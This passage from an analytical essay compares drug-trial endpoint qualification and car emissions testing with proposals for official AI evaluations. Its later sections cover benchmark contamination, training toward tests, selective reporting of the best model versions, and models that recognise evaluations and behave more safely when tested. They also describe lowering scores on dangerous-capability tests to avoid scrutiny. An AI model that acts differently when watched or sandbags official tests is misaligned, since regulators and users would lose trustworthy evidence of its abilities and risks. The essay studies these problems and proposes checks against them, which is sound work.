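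The composite had a different problem, which was that nobody could easily say what its score meant. Seconds and correct answers can't be averaged, so researchers convert each result to a z-score:

z = (patient's result − average of a reference group) ÷ standard deviation of that group

They reverse the sign for tests where a higher number is worse, then average the three z-scores to get the MSFC. Suppose a patient takes two seconds longer to walk 25 feet than she did a year ago. If walking times in the reference group have a standard deviation of two seconds, her walking score falls by 1 and her MSFC by about 0.33. If the reference group is more varied, with a standard deviation of eight seconds, her MSFC falls by only 0.08, because the same slowing counts for much less relative to the other two tests. A doctor can't tell from either figure whether she can still cross a road before the lights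 change.

The peg and number tests also drew practical objections. Patients got better at both with practice, which could look like a benefit from the drug. Many disliked the number test, and some refused to take it.

LaRocca and colleagues report that most new trials included the Multiple Sclerosis Functional Composite (MSFC), but difficulty interpreting it limited its use as the primary endpoint in trials meant to win approval. Among recent trials, Meyer-Moock and colleagues found 50 that used the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS) as a primary or secondary outcome and nine that used the MSFC.

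An early attempt to rely on the composite may have discouraged others. The IMPACT trial, published in 2002, tested interferon beta-1a in 436 people with a progressive form of the disease and used the MSFC as its primary endpoint. Patients on the drug worsened less on the MSFC but showed no visible benefit on the EDSS. The MSFC might have detected a benefit that the EDSS missed, or a change that made no difference to patients' lives.

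### A replacement that sought qualification

In 2012 the society formed a consortium to get better measures qualified, which makes multiple sclerosis an unusually direct test of the claim that qualification helps new measures displace old ones. The consortium kept the walk and the peg test, replaced the number test with one in which patients match symbols to digits, and added a chart of faint letters to test vision. It pooled data on more than 12,000 patients from 14 trials.

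In EMA's *Qualification opinion on Multiple sclerosis clinical outcome assessment (MSCOA)* (2020), the committee agreed that the four tests were objective, reliable and sensitive to change, but it doubted that they measured disability, which it understood as difficulty with daily activities and social roles. The consortium had asked patients how much their condition interfered with everyday tasks. Their answers matched results reasonably well on the walk and peg tests but poorly on the vision and symbol tests. The tests also left out fatigue, which 90% of the patients in a related survey said affected their daily lives.

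Neither the walk test nor the peg test agreed with the EDSS much better than chance on which patients had got worse during a trial (kappas of 0.02 and 0.01). The committee found this so odd that it questioned the pooled data. Some of the disagreement may have come from the EDSS itself, since two clinicians often score the same patient differently.

The committee decided that companies could not use the walk and peg tests, singly or together, as the primary measure of disability unless they also included a scale of daily functioning, such as the EDSS. A company could combine the EDSS with the two tests, but the tests should not account for most of the drug's apparent effect.

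The committee's objections were serious, and ignoring them would have been careless. But the EDSS had never gone through the same examination. The committee required evidence of how the new tests related to patients' lives, yet it accepted the EDSS as a suitable companion for them while acknowledging that the scale mostly measured movement, especially walking. In this case, the qualification procedure strengthened the position of a measure that had not itself been qualified.

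In the United States, the consortium narrowed its request to the symbol test, as a measure of how fast patients process information. The FDA accepted the consortium's plan in April 2020 (*Drug Development Tool Qualification Plan Determination*) but had not qualified the test by October 2024.

Companies were already using the timed walk before either decision. *Measuring Treatment Response in Progressive Multiple Sclerosis* notes that two large trials, INFORMS and ASCEND, had included it in their primary outcomes. Combined measures of this kind count many more patients as getting worse. *Biomarkers of Progression Independent of Relapse Activity* reports worsening in 59.5% of patients using the EDSS with the walk and peg tests, compared with 24.7% using the EDSS alone. Some of the extra cases could be false alarms, and the same review warns that combining measures can add noise.

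The EDSS was still regularly used as a primary endpoint in 2025. Sanofi's main trial of tolebrutinib in progressive disease, published that April, relied on it alone. In November Roche reported a trial of fenebrutinib that counted patients as worse if they declined on the EDSS, the timed walk or the peg test. So after more than thirty years the timed walk and the peg test, both parts of the MSFC, have become established, but as additions to the EDSS, which the MSFC was supposed to improve on.

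### What became of the qualified tools

Critics of the American programme now often repeat a finding that originated with Yang and colleagues. They work at the drug company Genentech, which has an interest in easier rules, but their evidence is public. They went through the 86 clinical outcome assessments on the FDA's website and searched the agency's approval documents for the seven it had qualified by 10 October 2024. Three of the seven had contributed to the assessment of 11 medicines, always as secondary or exploratory endpoints rather than primary ones. Only one of the seven had reached a drug's label, where a company may describe the benefits it has shown.

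Much of this follows from the limited role the FDA had agreed to rather than from the quality of the tools. In its letters, the agency qualified all seven for "exploratory use" and said they needed more work. An exploratory endpoint can suggest ideas for later research but does not decide whether a trial has succeeded. Companies therefore had little reason to spend money on a tool that could not help them win approval, and without their trials nobody would produce the evidence for a larger role. Yang and colleagues add that the FDA's guidance does not explain how a tool would move up from exploratory use.

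Time was also short, because the FDA qualified five of the seven in November 2017 or later, and a company that adopted one in a new late-stage trial might not have had an approved drug by 2024.

The closest comparison between a qualified measure and an old one is in depression. The Symptoms of Major Depressive Disorder Scale is a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. It entered the FDA's programme in September 2010, and the FDA qualified it for exploratory use seven years later (FDA, 2017). Chen, in *DDT COA Qualification Review*, noted that no randomised trial of a depression treatment had yet used the scale, and that the FDA might later extend its use to primary endpoints. By October 2024 the scale had not contributed to the assessment of any approved drug. Companies could use the older Hamilton scale as a primary endpoint, even though the FDA had not qualified it, because the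 FDA's guidance listed it.

Something similar happened in chronic lung disease. The FDA had qualified two symptom diaries, but when a company asked to use one as a secondary endpoint, the agency preferred to keep it exploratory. Trials of three drugs had included the diaries, but all three labels instead reported results from St George's Respiratory Questionnaire, which dates from the early 1990s and had not been qualified by the FDA.

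The Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, the only qualified tool in wide use, was already popular before the FDA qualified it in 2020, so qualification can't have caused that earlier use. The questionnaire appeared in 2000 and asks people with heart failure about their symptoms and daily limits. Before qualifying it, the FDA had considered its results for several drugs, starting with eplerenone in 2003.

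New measures can also become endpoints without the qualification programme. *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* (Pagliarulo, 2025) reports an FDA official's example from multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The agency had accepted a measure of the few cancer cells left after treatment by working with groups of researchers and companies outside the programme.

### How new tools preserve old ones

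Biomarkers for kidney injury show another way for an old measure to survive. Laboratories have long looked for kidney damage by measuring creatinine and urea, waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail to remove them. Healthy tissue can make up for damaged tissue, so these levels may not rise until the damage is extensive. In 2008 the FDA and the EMA accepted seven urine markers for use in rat studies. The FDA said existing tests could detect damage only about a week after it began, while the new markers could detect it within hours.

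Yet the agencies accepted the seven markers for use alongside the traditional blood tests. The FDA set the same condition in 2018, when it qualified a panel of six urine markers for early trials in healthy volunteers. After ten more years of work, the new markers had been extended from rats to people but had not replaced the old tests.

This was probably sensible. Creatinine shows how well the kidneys are working, while several of the urine markers show injury to particular cells, so the old and new tests measure partly different things. In safety testing, an unnecessary test also usually does less harm than a missed danger. Officials who qualified a new test for dangerous AI capabilities might well keep the old one for the same reason.

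Primary endpoints are different, because a company generally wants to judge whether its drug has worked by one result. But regulators have tied new tools to old measures here too. The FDA's context of use for the new depression questionnaire covers patients who score above 18 on the Hamilton scale, so a company using the questionnaire as qualified would have to give patients the Hamilton interview first. When developers proposed a wearable sensor to measure walking speed, the FDA suggested that they also collect results from an established test, such as the timed 25-foot walk, for comparison.

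In 2013 the EMA qualified a computer model that simulates Alzheimer's trials, and the FDA separately endorsed it. The model predicts scores on the ADAS-Cog, so it is most useful to companies that keep using that scale. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program*, by FDA officials Reasner, Sekar and Bent (2026), describes two AI tools, recently accepted for development, as potentially better ways to capture existing endpoints.

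Regulators have to compare a new tool with something, and the old measure is usually what they have data on. But each time they use it for comparison, they give companies another reason to keep it, even though nobody has examined whether it should stay in use.

### How far the evidence goes

The three old endpoints show that a measure can last for decades without qualification, but not that a qualified measure would be easier to replace. The FDA's biomarker programme began in 2007, according to *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025), and all three endpoints were more than twenty years old by then. Almost every measure in medicine is unqualified, so almost every outdated measure will be unqualified too, whatever effect qualification has.

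The record of the qualified tools doesn't show whether official status keeps old measures in use, because a tool has to become established before anyone can be stuck with it, and most of these never did. By July 2025 the FDA had not qualified any biomarker as a surrogate endpoint. If it had qualified a depression scale as a primary endpoint and 50 companies had built their trials around it, the result might have been very different.

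The old measures had official support as well as precedent. The guidance that lists the Hamilton scale is official, and companies may find it more useful than a qualification. In multiple sclerosis, Meyer-Moock and colleagues describe an EMA guideline that recommends specific cut-offs for worsening on the EDSS: a rise of one point for patients who start at 5.5 or below, and half a point for those who start higher. A company that uses the EDSS can adopt these cut-offs, while the developer of a rival measure has to justify its own.

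Official documents can also list a measure without favouring it. The FDA warns in its compendium of clinical outcome assessments that a listing does not mean a measure should be the primary endpoint, and that newer measures may be missing. A cautious company might still consider a listed measure safer than an unlisted one.

In the three diseases, whether the old measure stayed in use roughly matched the guidance. Its use declined most in Duchenne, where the FDA recommended no particular measure, and in early Alzheimer's disease, where the FDA suggested an alternative. It lasted best in multiple sclerosis, where European guidance supported it in detail. This fits the idea that guidance keeps measures in use, but there are only three cases, and the cause could run the other way, since regulators tend to write about the measures that companies already use. The MSFC, the alternative to the EDSS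 in multiple sclerosis, was also hard to interpret, so the EDSS might have survived without the guidance.

If guidance does keep old measures in use, critics of official AI tests may have more reason to worry about guidance than about formal qualification. An agency could publish informal advice that names three acceptable benchmarks without stating a context of use or providing a file of evidence. Developers might rely on that list more heavily than on a formal qualification, though it would lack the limits that defenders of qualification value.

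### What would settle the question

A good test of whether official status keeps old measures in use would start with ones that have a clearly better rival. Researchers would group these measures by whether a regulator had qualified them, named them in guidance or done neither, and record how quickly new trials switched to the rival. They would have to compare measures that were about equally popular at the start, because popular measures are harder to replace and also more likely to attract official attention.

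Researchers could now answer part of the question with two natural experiments. The FDA's drug programme qualified the Kansas City questionnaire for exploratory use, but its device programme qualified it as a primary or secondary endpoint. If heart-failure device trials have since adopted it as a primary endpoint much faster than drug trials have, the terms of qualification probably matter. European regulators have accepted stride velocity as a primary endpoint in Duchenne, so researchers could also compare its use in European and American trials, although many companies run a single trial for both markets.

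Both comparisons would show whether qualification attracts companies to a new measure. To learn whether it also keeps companies using a measure for too long, researchers need a widely used qualified tool that someone has clearly improved on. AIM-NASH, the liver-biopsy software, could become that case, since American and European regulators have qualified it and software improves quickly. If companies were still using the 2025 version several years after a more accurate program appeared, while companies in fields without a qualified program had switched to better software, qualification would be the most likely reason.

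## Would developers train their systems toward an official evaluation?

Few of the FDA's qualified tools have mattered enough to a product's success to be worth gaming. AI developers would have more reason to game an evaluation if they had to pass it to sell their models to hospitals. They already raise their scores on benchmarks that no regulator has approved, sometimes unintentionally, and they have ways of doing so that drug companies lack.

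### Ability and test-specific gain

A model's score on a test has two main parts:

score = ability + test-specific gain

Ability here means the score the model would get on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The test-specific gain is any extra score that comes from a connection with this test. Esposito and Zhang use a similar formula but add a term for random error that grows as a benchmark becomes less valid.

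Suppose hospitals may legally buy a medical chatbot only if it recognises at least 90% of the emergencies in an official set of cases. One developer's chatbot recognises 84%, so the developer trains it on cases that closely follow the official set's wording and format. Its official score rises to 92%, but it still recognises only 84% of emergencies in freshly written cases. The eight-point rise is all test-specific gain, and without it hospitals could not buy the chatbot. The chatbot misses 16 in every 100 emergencies, twice as many as a hospital would expect from the official result.

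Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, so training toward these tests would aim to lower the score. If officials let models that score below 20% skip a fuller study, a model that scores 26% on similar questions could avoid the study by scoring eight points lower on the official ones.

Training toward a test is harmless when it improves what the test measures. If the chatbot had also scored 92% on fresh cases, the developer would have done what the regulator wanted. Removing a model's knowledge of nerve agents to lower its score is also harmless, as long as the knowledge is gone and the model hasn't just learned to fail the official questions. Testing the model on new questions shows how much of an improvement carries over. If a model gains ten points on the official set and eight on a fresh one, most of its improvement is real.

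Even a real improvement can cost something elsewhere. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a model that economists use for employees whose employer can measure only part of their work. An AI system has limited effort to divide among several qualities, and its evaluation covers only some of them. The system behaves as if each quality had this weight:

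- measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is what the quality is really worth, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the system's behaviour.

A chatbot might have two equally valuable qualities, recognising emergencies and not alarming healthy people, and face a test that covers only the first. If w and r are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the first quality gets a weight of 1 and the second gets 0.5. If each quality also rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, 80% of the effort goes to emergencies, although an even split would be best. The official score would be genuine, but the chatbot would be about 37% worse at avoiding false alarms than with an even split.

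This result assumes a fixed amount of effort. A developer whose computing power grows each year might improve both qualities, though the unmeasured one would still get less than its share of the effort.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which often includes benchmark questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways these questions can enter the training data. Without intending to cheat, a developer may collect a copy of the benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, or practice exercises that resemble them. Some developers may also add test questions on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

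The effect can be large. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers trained small models on leaked test material. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, then beat models with 65 billion on most tasks. *CleanScore* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which trained four models from different families on the public wording of a hundred questions. Their accuracy on that wording rose by 25 points compared with control questions that had not leaked. Researchers leaked the questions deliberately in both cases, so the results show how much leakage can matter but not how common it is.

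*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents evidence that developers do train their systems toward evaluations. It examined four publicly available Chinese base models, which are language models that have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes went on to write the benchmark's next questions in order, with the answers, and in one case it reproduced a typo from the original.

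The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. ERNIE fully reproduced 96% of the questions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's model fully reproduced 9% of the questions in HumanEval and less than 1% of those in GSM8K. None of the four models fully reproduced any question from MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems.

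When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The lower score probably understates ERNIE's ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. But its ability could lie anywhere between the two scores, so it could rank anywhere from first to last.

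Other comparisons have found no such problem. *GIM* (2026) rated 47 model configurations separately on its public and private questions. The two sets of ratings were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, found that 28 models scored 3.8 points lower on average on its 30 public questions than on its 112 hidden ones. Leakage would have the opposite effect, but the benchmark's creators warn that the comparison is not a test for leakage, and the public questions may have been harder.

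These results are less reassuring than they look because a new benchmark's questions have had little time to reach training data. The plan for AusClinBench dates from July 2026, and its results were reported in October. An official evaluation that stayed in force for years would be more like HumanEval, which had been public for about five years when researchers found it in ERNIE.

Developers take the risk seriously too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model's training data might have included those older vulnerabilities, OpenAI also built a version of the test using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

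*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that keeping an evaluation's questions secret closes only one of these routes. For example, a model that can search the web may find an answer while taking the test.

### Training on similar tasks

A developer can also raise a score without seeing the test questions, by training on similar ones. Many people in AI call this "benchmaxxing". It is harder to judge than leakage, because training on similar tasks is also how a model gets better at them.

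Researchers can look for such training by slightly changing familiar tasks. A benchmark called MaxxBench does this to 89 programming tasks by altering the instructions or the starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models may have learned the originals too closely, but the altered tasks might also just be harder, and results for two recent models cannot rule that out.

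The same researchers found a more specific sign in Kimi-K3.1-Pro. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, models carry out tasks on a computer, and a hidden program checks their work. The researchers looked for cases where a model stated a rule from the hidden program that the task instructions hadn't mentioned. Kimi-K3.1-Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. For example, in a task about writing four-part harmony, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the program would check.

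Some of these may have been good guesses, since music textbooks give standard ranges for voices. An AI judge also did the counting. But in an earlier study, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and the newer model kept following the old rule. A model that was only guessing should have changed its behaviour.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for an experiment with a comparison group. It covers Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A company with the site's prompts from December 2024 had a head start on January 2025, because 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January. This happened even though users write new prompts every day, which should make the site hard to train toward.

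Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model, with data from the site making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mixture. They tested the versions on 500 other prompts from the site's users and had another AI model compare the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on the site's data did not improve their MMLU scores.

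This is partly a sign of overfitting, as Singh and colleagues suggest, but a model that learns to write answers people like may also have become a better chatbot. Nobody would expect that to improve its knowledge of chemistry or law. The gain is misleading when someone reads the score as a measure of general quality. Specifying a narrow context of use would help buyers see which conclusion the score supports.

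Programming benchmarks seem to have a similar problem. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites a study by Shibaev and colleagues in which improvements made for one benchmark carried over only partly to other evaluations.

### Picking the best version and the best result

A developer can raise its score on a test without training on anything related to it, by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies do this in private and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten privately between January and March.

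Part of the benefit is luck. Each version's rating reflects its quality plus some random error, and the highest of many ratings usually belongs to a version whose error was favourable. To check this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Each of those ratings had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the average copy by chance alone. Meta's versions were not identical, so its choice would also have favoured versions that users truly preferred. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how much choosing the best version raised the score in their simulations (100 points for ten versions in one place, 50 points for twenty in another), so their live experiment is better evidence.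 Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

The version of a model that does well on a test may not be the one people get. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

Selective reporting works similarly, but the developer chooses among results instead of models. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, a chatbot would answer 88% of a large pool of questions correctly, and each attempt uses about 260 questions drawn at random from that pool. The score will typically vary by about two points between attempts, and the chatbot has about a 16% chance of passing on a single attempt. If the developer can run the test ten times on the same chatbot and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 82%.

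### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves more carefully whenever it detects a test will get a better safety score than its ordinary behaviour would earn. The difference counts as test-specific gain even if the developer never trained the model on anything like the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them to identify which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts differently if it does.

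How often a model mentions being tested can be a poor guide to how often it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two successive Anthropic models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Judged by unprompted remarks alone, the newer model would have seemed less aware of being tested.

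Models' ability to recognise tests has begun to affect what evaluators conclude. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo thought the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly advises weighing the absence of observed failures against the company's findings on the model's awareness of evaluations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

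None of these figures measures how much recognition changes a score, and on tests of knowledge it may change little. Tests of behaviour give more reason to worry. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites research in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, and other work suggesting that a model may behave more safely because it learned about evaluations in training, even if it never mentions them. People would publish a great deal about how an official evaluation works, and some of that writing would probably end up in training data.

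### Europe's car test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately equipped its diesel cars with software that detected a laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

The gap in carbon dioxide emissions is a better guide to what an official test does to a whole industry, because most of it required no such fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures for European cars with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and motoring magazines. Its last report on the old test, the NEDC, covered about 1.3 million cars. Successive reports gave these estimates of how much more carbon dioxide new cars emitted on the road than in the official test:

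| Year of car | Extra emissions on the road |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% |
| 2011 | 25% |
| 2013 | 38% |
| 2014 | 40% |
| 2015 | 42% |
| 2016 | 42% |
| 2017 | 39% |

The council added data and revised its estimates from one report to the next, so differences of two or three points between neighbouring years mean little.

The growth came partly from carmakers learning to use the freedom that the NEDC's rules gave them. If the test had merely been too gentle, it would have made cars look better by roughly the same amount every year. Before the laboratory test, carmakers measured a car's resistance by letting it coast to a stop on a track, and they could do this on a very smooth surface with specially prepared tyres. They could also run the test with a fully charged battery and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured.

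Some of the growth had more innocent causes. Engines that switch off when a car stops save fuel, but they saved more in the test, which had long periods of standing still, than they do on most journeys. Drivers also used more air conditioning, which the test left out.

The official average CO2 emissions of new cars in the EU fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 118.5 in 2017, a drop of 30%. Adding each year's gap between official and real-world emissions gives about 184 grams on the road in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a drop of only 10%. Nearly two-thirds of the official reduction therefore occurred only in the test.

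The timing suggests that official consequences widened the gap. It grew by less than two points a year from 2001 to 2011, then by about four points a year until 2015, when carmakers had to meet a binding target for average emissions. National taxes based on the same figures also gave carmakers a reason to lower them. The gap stopped growing after 2015, before the new test replaced the old one. Carmakers may have run out of tricks by then, or the Volkswagen scandal may have made them more careful.

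### Entry thresholds in depression trials

In depression trials, much of the pressure is on the score that qualifies a patient to join. A company might admit only people who score at least 18 on the Hamilton scale, so that participants have symptoms the drug could improve. Clinics usually earn money for each patient they recruit, and clinicians may want to help someone who has asked to join. When a patient seems to score 16 or 17, the clinician can round one or two doubtful items up. Once the patient is in the trial, nobody has a reason to do that, so the next score tends to be lower even if the patient feels no different.

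Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues measured the effect in *Site Versus Centralized Raters in a Clinical Depression Trial* (2010). In a trial at two centres, a clinician at the site and another by video interviewed the same patients without knowing each other's scores. Patients needed a score above 17 from the site clinician to enter the trial. Of those who qualified, 35% received a score below that threshold from the remote clinician. At the end of the trial, the two groups of clinicians no longer differed significantly in their scores.

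Patients on placebo had improved by an average of 7.5 points according to the site clinicians' scores, but only 3.2 according to the remote clinicians' scores. The difference is about twice the usual advantage of an antidepressant over placebo on this scale.

Not all of that is inflation. Even if every clinician had scored honestly, the trial would have admitted more people whose site score happened to be too high than too low. The same effect helps a company with 27 private versions on a leaderboard. Selecting on a noisy score makes results look too good even when no one cheats, so a rule against cheating does not prevent it.

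Inflated entry scores do not make a drug look better than placebo, because they affect both groups. They benefit the people who fill in the form and mostly hurt the company, which ends up with mildly ill patients whom the drug can't help much. Many companies have responded by using one scale to admit patients and another to judge the drug, or by keeping the entry threshold secret from the clinics.

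### Why AI is easier to tune than a drug

An AI developer can adjust a model, run an automated evaluation overnight and adjust it again, hundreds of times before release. A drug company can't tune a drug to its trial endpoint this way. Once chemists have made a molecule, its effect on patients doesn't depend on the scale used to measure it. The company can choose among molecules, but each late-stage trial is expensive and takes years, so it gets only a few attempts. Cars fall in between, since engineers can retune an engine for a test but can't rebuild the whole car every night.

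Drug companies can still game a trial through its design. They can compare their drug with too low a dose of a rival, leave out patients who are likely to do badly, or begin by giving everyone a placebo and dropping those who improve. They can also choose which results to publish. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with the published literature. The FDA had judged 38 positive, and companies had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, companies had left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as if they were positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

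But Turner's team could expose this only because the FDA had the full set of trials. Companies had registered the trials with the agency, with their endpoints and planned analyses, before anyone knew the results, so selective publication misled doctors far more than it misled the regulator.

Similar rules would deal with some of the gaming in AI. A regulator could require developers to register the exact version of a model before an official test, allow them only one attempt, and publish every result. Singh and colleagues ask Chatbot Arena to adopt similar rules, which would prohibit withdrawing scores and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. A qualified evaluation's context of use could include these conditions, whereas an informal leaderboard can change its policy or make exceptions for large companies. Official status might reduce gaming in this way.

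Registration does much less to address training toward the test. A reviewer who reads a drug trial's plan carefully can often find flaws in its design. But when a developer has trained a model toward a test, the problem is in the model, so the evaluators can follow every rule and still get a misleading score.

### Penalties and independent tests

Volkswagen paid billions of dollars in the United States alone for cheating on emissions tests, and several of its managers faced criminal charges. Official laboratories had missed the excess emissions, which researchers at West Virginia University found by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Severe penalties and independent tests like these probably discourage outright fraud, and an AI developer that secretly trained on stolen official questions would take a similar risk.

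Penalties have less effect on gaming that breaks no rule. Most of what carmakers did to lower their carbon dioxide figures was legal, and practising on questions that resemble an official test would probably be legal too. Intent is also hard to prove when test questions could have reached the training data by accident.

Better test rules made the gap between cars' official and road emissions much smaller, but it began to grow again within five years. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that road emissions from German cars under the new test, the WLTP, exceeded official ones by about 8% for cars from 2018 and about 14% for those from 2022.

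Europe has also required new cars to record their real fuel consumption since 2021, so officials can now see the gap between that and the official figure. The nearest equivalent for AI is for independent evaluators to write new questions and compare the results with the official score. They may not need the developer's help, because anyone who can use a model can apply the method in *CleanScore*, which compares the model's accuracy on the public wording of a question with its accuracy on independently written versions that require the same answer and reasoning. This comparison cannot prove that a developer trained on the test. A regulator would not need to settle this if it counted only the score on the rewritten versions, because a developer would then gain nothing from its model having memorised the originals, whether or not the developer intended it.

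Official status would also change which developers have the most reason to train toward the test. On a leaderboard, every developer gains from a few more points. If the test instead had a pass mark of 90%, a developer whose chatbot scores 97% would have little reason to train toward it, while one at 88% might lose the whole hospital market without two more points. Fresh questions would therefore be most useful to regulators for checking models that have only just passed.

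## Would an official evaluation saturate before it could be replaced?

Fresh questions expose a model that has only learned the old ones, but they don't help once models can answer nearly any question, old or new. The test is then saturated, and a regulator that wants to tell the leading models apart needs a harder one. Whether it could get one in time depends on how long AI tests stay useful and how long an official revision takes.

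### How fast benchmarks saturate

The best recent data come from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when nobody can statistically separate the top models' scores and those scores are close to the benchmark's apparent ceiling. They measured this with an index based on the five best models:

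S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models is small compared with random error. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as highly saturated if its index was 0.7 or more, which means the fifth model trails the first by no more than about 0.6 of a standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level.

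Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The upward trend with age was not statistically significant. The figure for young benchmarks matters most to a regulator, because every saturated test in that group had lasted less than two years. The figure for old benchmarks suggests that age alone is a poor guide to whether a test still works. That figure may also be too low, because the sample included only benchmarks with up-to-date leaderboards and so left out those that everyone had abandoned.

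The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how random error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. A test with 500 questions is treated as having about 22. If its best model scores 95% and its fifth-best 91%, its saturation index is 0.76, which counts as highly saturated. With all 500 questions counted, the index is 0.002, and the test separates the two models easily. When the researchers used the full count, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category out of five.

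The index can also be high when the top models all do equally badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that such a test may become useful again when better models arrive.

Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and those written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Keeping the questions hidden made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions, too few to show whether secrecy would protect an official test.

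Some well-known tests have saturated quickly. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding on which models surpassed human performance within eighteen months. The hacking test ExploitBench appeared in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released four months later, scored 100% on it.

### SWE-bench Verified

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified served much the same purpose as an official test would. It is derived from SWE-bench, which came out in 2023 and consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and tries to write a fix. Hidden software tests from the project then check whether the fix works.

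OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench as one of several measures of how well models could act on their own under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, but many of the tasks turned out to be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them, with three developers checking each task. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them, and chose 500 of the rest. Its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. OpenAI warned even then that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the material.

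Developers soon began reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in most major model releases. The scores rose quickly at first and then more slowly, with the best going from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI asked in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

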